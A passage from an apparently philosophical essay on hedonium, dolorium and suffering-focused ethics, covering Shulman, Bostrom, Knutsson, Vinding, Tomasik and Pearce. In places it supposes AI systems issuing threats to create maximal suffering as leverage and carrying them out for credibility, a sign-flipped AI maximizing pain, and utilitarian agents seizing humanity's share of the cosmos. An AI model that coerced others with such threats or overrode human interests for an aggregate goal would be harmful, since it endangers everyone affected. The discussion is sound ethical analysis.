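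Such a bargain has to last, and Shulman and Bostrom worry about how humans could keep their share once digital minds vastly outnumber them. They suggest, among other things, creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the bargain, though they recognize that engineering a mind's preferences to secure its consent may itself be objectionable. A majority of strict utilitarians would instead take the ten million galaxies as soon as they could do so without too much risk.

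### Many mild pleasures or a few intense ones

Even if the utilitarian gets all the galaxies, it isn't obvious that they should contain supreme bliss. Trammell's argument that a maximizer may do better with mediocre experiences depends on costs that rise faster than quality. To see how this works, take a budget of 100 and suppose that each site costs 4 to reach, plus v² to bring it to a pleasure level of v. (The formula is only an illustration.)

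| Pleasure at each site (v) | Cost per site (4 + v²) | Sites within budget | Total pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 8 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 | 20 |

The robots use most of their resources on travel at v = 1, and on the last, most resource-intensive improvements at v = 4. The best plan is v = 2, where improving each site takes as many resources as reaching it. If travel took fewer resources, the best v would be lower, and if it took almost none, the robots should spread an enormous number of barely noticeable pleasures across space.

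Trammell's finding that limited time favors higher quality follows from the falling returns to expansion. Suppose the robots can reach only five sites before time runs out. Stopping at v = 2 would leave 60 of the 100 units unspent and produce a total of 10. Spending all 100 units would raise each site to v = 4, for a total of 20.

Someone who dislikes the idea of a universe full of mild pleasures could reject simply adding up well-being. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe "critical-level" views, on which a life adds value only to the extent that its well-being exceeds some threshold. If each site holds one being and the threshold is 1, the best level in the example rises from 2 to about 3.2.

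Shulman and Bostrom point out that if a mind's well-being grows more slowly than the resources needed to build it, vast numbers of tiny minds would produce the most total well-being, and if it grows faster, a few giant minds would. They think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds turned out to be best.

### Which matter would feel anything?

Bostrom warns that an AI with a mistaken test for pleasure could remove something essential to it and fill the universe with unconscious, worthless computation. Avoiding this requires knowing what pleasure physically is.

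Michael Edward Johnson co-founded the Qualia Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies consciousness. He grants that pleasure and pain in the human brain are extremely complicated, but suspects that valence itself is a simple property of conscious systems. His symmetry theory of valence assumes that some mathematical object could represent everything about what an experience is like. According to the theory, the more symmetrical that object is, the better the experience feels.

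Nobody knows how to write down such an object for a real experience, so the institute proposed an indirect test with brain imaging. A brain's wiring has natural patterns of vibration, a little like the notes of a guitar string, and researchers can use scans to estimate how active each one is. The institute predicts that the active patterns will harmonize when people feel good and clash when they feel bad. Even a clear success would only establish a correlation in humans, who can report how they feel. Concluding that a symmetrical piece of purpose-built hardware is in bliss would be a big further step.

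If Johnson is right, hedonium could be very simple. The AI safety researcher Armstrong (2015) argues in *Hedonium's semantic problem* that it would have to be complicated. He starts with a program that sets a counter called "My_happiness" to its maximum and endlessly repeats the statement that it has ultimate happiness. The label can't be what makes the program happy, because if the English words "happiness" and "suffering" swapped meanings, the same statement would mean that it had ultimate suffering.

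Armstrong thinks that a mental state gets its meaning from its connections to the world and to the rest of the mind. Suppose the blissful experience involves remembering an earlier happy day. Labeling a file "memory" doesn't make it one, because someone could relabel it "spatula" without changing how the program runs. The program has to form, retrieve and use memories in a way that would let an outsider recognize them whatever their label. A real expectation can also turn out right or wrong, but in identical copies of one moment it would always be right or always be wrong. A designer who added all this would end up with a large population of varied agents who interact and explore, and who are also extremely happy. Armstrong says he probably wouldn't object to that future, but doubts that "hedonium" is the best name for it.

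One commenter replied that Armstrong had explained what a mind needs to mean something, which may not be what it needs to feel something. This seems right, since a mouse can presumably be in pain without a concept of pain, and swapping two English words wouldn't change how it feels. Another commenter proposed filling the universe with human brains under constant pleasure stimulation, which would surely feel real pleasure while doing little else. Armstrong answered that if you could lobotomize these people without changing anything, they might as well be lobotomized already. But that doesn't show that they feel nothing, and he described his post as an argument, not a conclusion.

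Uncertainty about which designs feel pleasure can lead an agent that maximizes expected pleasure to choose one that probably feels nothing. Suppose a humanlike digital mind certainly feels pleasure, while a stripped-down design has only a 1% chance of feeling anything but would yield 1,000 times as much pleasure per joule if it did. The stripped-down design has ten times the expected yield, so the agent would build it everywhere, with a 99% chance of filling the universe with matter that feels nothing. It would do much better to investigate first, since delay would sacrifice relatively little pleasure. The LessWrong commenter who offered to spare a galaxy raised a similar concern, asking what would happen if the designers had missed something, and suggested letting actual people look for better forms of utilitronium by experimenting on their own minds.

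## Dolorium and the priority of suffering

Anyone who knew how to make hedonium would probably know much of what it takes to make dolorium. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) asks whether one would take more energy than the other. He considers computing hardware efficient enough to run emulations of animal nervous systems on very little energy. He calls hedonium's pleasure per joule H and dolorium's pain per joule D. In a passage that Knutsson quotes, he writes that "by symmetry" his default expectation is that H = D.

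### Is pain easier to make than pleasure?

Shulman seems to mean that we should expect the two rates to be equal unless we have a reason to think otherwise. Animals' worst pains seem stronger than their best pleasures, which might be such a reason. Shulman responds with an evolutionary argument that he later developed with Bostrom: a deadly injury may hurt more than an orgasm pleases, but designed minds needn't share that imbalance. He also sees nothing problematic about pleasures intense enough to make up for great pains.

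Because of his doubts about units of pleasure and pain, Knutsson suspects that it is meaningless to ask which is more energy-efficient, just as it would be for fear and pride. Shulman thinks the symmetry seems to hold if we look at agents' choices and the number of neuron-equivalents involved. Knutsson asks how such choices support a claim about the best possible hardware. Counting neurons doesn't help either, because we would first have to know which amounts of pleasure and pain are equal. This is a strong objection to claiming to know that H = D, but a weaker one to assuming it by default, since someone who can't say what the units are has no grounds for expecting pain to be more efficient.

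Knutsson also points out that H and D leave out the energy needed to create the hardware. Suppose that both kinds yield one unit per joule, but that designing hedonium takes 900 joules and designing dolorium only 100. Someone with 1,000 joules could make 100 units of pleasure or 900 units of pain. Someone with a million joules could make 999,100 units of pleasure or 999,900 of pain. The energy used for a one-time design would therefore matter a lot to a small group and hardly at all to a civilization with a supercluster to fill. If each copy of hedonium took more energy to build than each copy of dolorium, the relative gap would not shrink in this way.

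People who reject hedonism have another reason to expect good things to take more resources than bad ones. If Yudkowsky is right that a good experience has to be connected to reality and to other people, it needs senses, memory and company, which all use energy. Agony doesn't need these connections, since it is about as bad in isolation as anywhere else.

Magnus Vinding (2022), in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, doubts that even the best possible pleasure could match the worst possible pain. He accepts much of the evolutionary story. He answers the objection that a powerful man who fathers a huge number of children gains more than he would lose by dying, arguing that this takes continual effort, whereas a single death ends everything. His doubt comes from the possibility that cravings motivate us and that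 what we call pleasure may be only relief when a craving fades. If so, no state is better than perfect contentment. Some Epicureans similarly held that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure.

If this is true, H is zero, because even the best hardware can only reach contentment. A classical utilitarian who came to believe this would keep the same ethics but lose every reason to make hedonium except to replace suffering.

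Vinding cites a meditator, Roger Thisdell, who reports many kinds of unusually intense bliss but denies that pleasure exists as something positive. Other people describe their unusual experiences very differently. Pearce (2026) recalls that Dostoevsky, who had epilepsy, told a friend about "a happiness unthinkable in the normal state". The pleasure of an unexpected joke also doesn't seem to relieve any craving. Introspection doesn't seem able to settle the matter, and Vinding is right that most of us have felt neither the greatest pleasure nor the worst suffering.

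He adds that freedom from evolution may not last. If future minds compete with each other, and if intense suffering motivates them better than pleasure does, the survivors may suffer intensely too. This is a reason to doubt that designers will be free to choose bliss, though it has no bearing on the values of H and D.

### How much hedonium makes up for dolorium?

Shulman proposed distinguishing classical utilitarians from "negative-biased" ones by the rate at which they would trade hedonium for dolorium. If H = D, a classical utilitarian will accept one joule's worth of dolorium in return for anything more than one joule's worth of hedonium. Someone who gives pain a thousand times as much weight as pleasure will want more than 1,000 joules' worth.

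Knutsson thinks this test mixes a question of value with a question of fact. If w is the weight that someone gives to pain, the number of joules of hedonium needed to make up for one joule of dolorium is

w × D / H.

A person who asks for 1,000 might have w = 1,000 and believe that H = D. Or they might be a classical utilitarian, with w = 1, who believes that dolorium is a thousand times as efficient as hedonium. We can't tell which from the answer alone. Knutsson usually finds it more useful to ask people about familiar things, such as whether they would prevent one person's daylong torture or add some pleasant days to the end of many lives. An advantage of Shulman's test is that it uses joules, which are well defined.

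A universe could be 99.9% hedonium and 0.1% dolorium, at equal intensity. On a scale where a universe of pure hedonium scores +1 and an empty universe scores 0, a classical utilitarian would give it 0.999 − 0.001 = +0.998, which is nearly perfect. Someone who weights pain a thousand times as heavily as pleasure would give it 0.999 − 1 = −0.001, which is slightly worse than an empty universe.

| Share of dolorium | Pain and pleasure count equally | Pain counts 1,000 times as much | Only pain counts |
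|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 0.05% | +0.999 | +0.4995 | −0.0005 |
| 0.1% | +0.998 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| 1% | +0.98 | −9.01 | −0.01 |

The last two columns agree at 0.1% dolorium only by coincidence. Halving the dolorium would make the universe good for someone who weights pain a thousand times as heavily as pleasure, but for an absolute negative utilitarian, no amount of hedonium can make up for any dolorium.

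Shulman's argument has force against people who give pain extra weight only because the worst pains they know of are stronger than the best pleasures. Many suffering-focused writers say this isn't their reason. Brian Tomasik, in Reducing Suffering's *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, rejects the idea that extreme suffering is inherently stronger than extreme happiness. He holds that the two are incomparable and that preventing suffering takes priority anyway. Another defender of the suffering-focused view thinks it would be far worse to give someone a headache for a day than to temporarily remove their consciousness on their wedding day, although the wedding may well be the more intense experience.

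Vinding argues that a missing pleasure isn't a problem for anyone if nobody exists who needs it, whereas suffering is a problem for whoever feels it. When Shulman says that great pleasures and great pains could be "satisfying on balance", Vinding asks whom the balance satisfies. Some sufferers would say that nothing could make up for what they are going through. The question is especially awkward for a universe containing both hedonium and dolorium. A runner may accept sore legs for the joy of finishing a race, but the dolorium would feel none of the hedonium's pleasure.

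Classical utilitarianism implies that torturing some beings could be right if it gave others enough pleasure. According to Vinding, classical utilitarians usually reply that nobody should do this in practice or that the case is unrealistic, but neither reply removes the implication. Absolute negative utilitarianism has a similar problem, because it implies that an empty universe is better than a galaxy of flourishing people if even one of them stubs a toe. Giving pain a large but finite weight avoids this second result, but still permits torture if it produces enough pleasure.

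Each side can also accuse the other of bias. Evolution may have made us overrate suffering, but it may also have given us what the philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls an "existence bias", a readiness to do almost anything to keep existing. Vinding thinks this bias makes us too willing to believe that happiness outweighs suffering.

### How dolorium could come about

Shulman uses the word "dolorium", and Knutsson uses it when replying to him, but few other writers do. Vinding discusses the state of matter that produces the most pain per unit of energy without calling it dolorium. Most of the relevant writing is about s-risks (suffering risks), which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* describes as risks of suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". The guide distinguishes incidental s-risks, which are side effects of pursuing some large-scale goal, from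 agential ones, in which someone intends harm, and natural ones, which involve no agent. Dolorium would nearly always need an agent, because matter is unlikely to arrange itself for maximum pain by chance.

Malice is the most obvious motive for making dolorium, but ordinary cruelty would not lead to it. A tyrant who hates particular people wants those people to suffer, so he has to preserve their memories and personalities, which takes energy that could otherwise produce more suffering. He would want dolorium only if he wanted as much suffering as possible and didn't care who suffered.

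Conflict between powerful agents is dangerous even when none of them wants anyone to suffer, because one could threaten to make dolorium to get something else. For example, an AI that wants territory could threaten to make it unless a rival that cares about suffering gives way. Since dolorium yields the most pain per joule, this may be the most efficient threat available. The AI never has to make any if the rival gives in, but if the rival refuses, the AI may carry out the threat so that others will believe its future threats.

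Dolorium could also result from a mistake. If a misplaced minus sign reversed the goal of an AI meant to maximize pleasure minus pain (P − N), it would maximize pain minus pleasure (N − P), and the best universe by that measure is full of dolorium. Most goals are less dangerous to reverse. A reversed paperclip maximizer would get rid of paperclips, and a reversed AI that counted only pleasure would get rid of pleasure. But an AI built to minimize suffering would instead maximize it, so the people most worried about dolorium have particular reason to guard against this error. The error should be easy to notice in a weak system, which would behave terribly in tests, but it would be much harder to correct if it appeared after the AI had become powerful.

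Tomasik and many others who write about s-risks worry a great deal about suffering that nobody wants but that arises as a by-product. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, he describes people taking wild animals to other planets they settle, or deliberately seeding life throughout the galaxy. They might also run simulations containing many copies of wild animals, most of which die painfully soon after birth. One negative-leaning utilitarian put the chance that space colonization would do more harm than good at about 70%, because some of the computing power would probably go to simulating suffering or torture.

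Such by-products would be much less efficient at producing pain than dolorium. If they yield a thousandth as much per joule, a civilization that spends 1% of its energy on them causes as much pain as one that spends 0.001% on dolorium. But many people already want to spread life or run simulations, and hardly anyone wants dolorium, so it is reasonable to focus more on by-products unless threats or errors turn out to be fairly likely to create dolorium.

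An s-risk need not make the future bad by a classical utilitarian's standards. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* gives the example of an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones. This would be far more suffering than there has ever been on Earth, but there would be ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one. If all their feelings are equally strong, even someone who weights pain a thousand times as heavily as pleasure would consider the future excellent overall.

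*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) considers both possibilities. An AI powerful enough to fill space with suffering might also be able to stop anyone else from doing so.

### Pearce and gradients of bliss

Pearce has argued since the 1990s that people should abolish suffering by redesigning the biology behind it. He thinks classical utilitarianism implies a duty to make utilitronium, but he promotes a future in which minds still have better and worse moments, all of them pleasant. He calls these "information-sensitive gradients of intelligent bliss", which the EA Forum's *David Pearce* contrasts with "indiscriminate maxed-out bliss".

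Differences in how good moments feel would guide behavior as pain does now. Someone who touched a hot stove would feel less wonderful, and so would move their hand. Pearce compares this to lovemaking, which has peaks and dips but is generally pleasurable throughout. The worst moments of future lives could be better than the best moments of ours. He hopes that changing a dozen or so genes could make unpleasant experience trivial, though he acknowledges that most traits depend on many genes and that most genes affect several traits. He used to expect the project to take hundreds of years, but progress in AI has led him to wonder whether it could happen this century.

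Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* is less optimistic. Tomasik says he is still very confused about why animals feel both pleasure and pain, which makes it hard to tell whether pleasure alone could motivate a mind. Even if it could, he thinks our robot descendants would be unlikely to care enough to build minds that way.

Pearce is more sympathetic to utilitronium than his preference for gradients suggests. He thinks it appeals to almost no one partly because people expect to lose their identity in it, whereas someone whose mood is permanently higher would keep most of their memories and values. But he isn't sure that this continuity would be real or that it matters, since people rarely complain that an orgasm lasts too long or that they lost their sense of identity during it.

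His main reasons for gradients are practical. If creatures were in constant ecstasy, their feelings would not be about anything in particular, and they would probably lose out to creatures that could respond to the world. Someone also has to maintain the universe. In 2026 he allowed that intelligent machines without feelings could do all the noticing and responding, leaving conscious beings free to enjoy uniform bliss. He calls this an option for the future, but more radical than what he is proposing.

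A classical utilitarian can reply that gradients reduce total pleasure. If a mind's experience varies evenly between 80 and 100 and a uniform mind could stay at 100, the varying mind loses a tenth of the possible value, and the energy it spends on thought adds to the loss. Across a supercluster, that tenth would be worth more than all the happiness in human history.

Pearce answers with a compromise that he admits is theoretically inelegant. Minds with gradients would keep an island or archipelago, and utilitronium would fill everything else within reach. He expects little resistance, because most people wouldn't care if someone converted a rock on the far side of the Moon. The compromise resembles Bostrom's preserve and recovers nearly all of the lost pleasure. A strict maximizer will still object to the island for the reason Häggström gave.

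The objection also matters much less to anyone whose priority is suffering. On the negative utilitarian view that Pearce describes, moral duties end once nobody suffers, so a missing tenth of pleasure is no failure. His recent remarks suggest that he emphasizes bliss partly to make the project more appealing. He says that suffering-focused ethics can be depressing and loses most of its audience, and that talk of "ending suffering" alarms people who worry about human extinction. Describing a blissful future makes clear that he has "paradise - rather than oblivion" in mind. He argues that classical utilitarianism, with its duty to make utilitronium, may threaten intelligent life more than negative utilitarianism does. A negative utilitarian has a reason to keep people around, because only they or their successors could end the suffering of wild animals.

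The knowledge needed for all this could also make possible "hyperpain", pain far beyond anything evolution has produced. Pearce wants to make hyperpain impossible in living things. An abstract for a 2025 talk on his website, HedWeb, describes creatures that function normally "without experience below hedonic zero", the point where feelings turn from good to bad. In 2026 he imagined a powerful AI guarding the genomes that make them resistant to suffering. This could protect existing species from tampering, but it wouldn't stop someone from building something new that is designed to suffer.

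Pearce is confident that ordinary digital computers will never have unified experiences. If he is right, nobody could run dolorium on them, and Tomasik's simulated animals would feel nothing. His claim doesn't rule out dolorium made of living tissue. Surgeons produced an ecstatic feeling in a patient by electrically stimulating the dorsal anterior insula, a small region of the brain, and Pearce writes that superintelligence should optimize all accessible matter and energy "likewise". He then asked several chatbots to outline a program for growing clusters of the kind of nerve cells found there in a laboratory and keeping them in perpetual ecstasy. One called them "standalone bliss reactors", and another objected that the tissue could not consent. Nobody knows whether such a cluster would feel anything on its own. If it would, a cluster grown from the cells involved in pain might feel something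 too.
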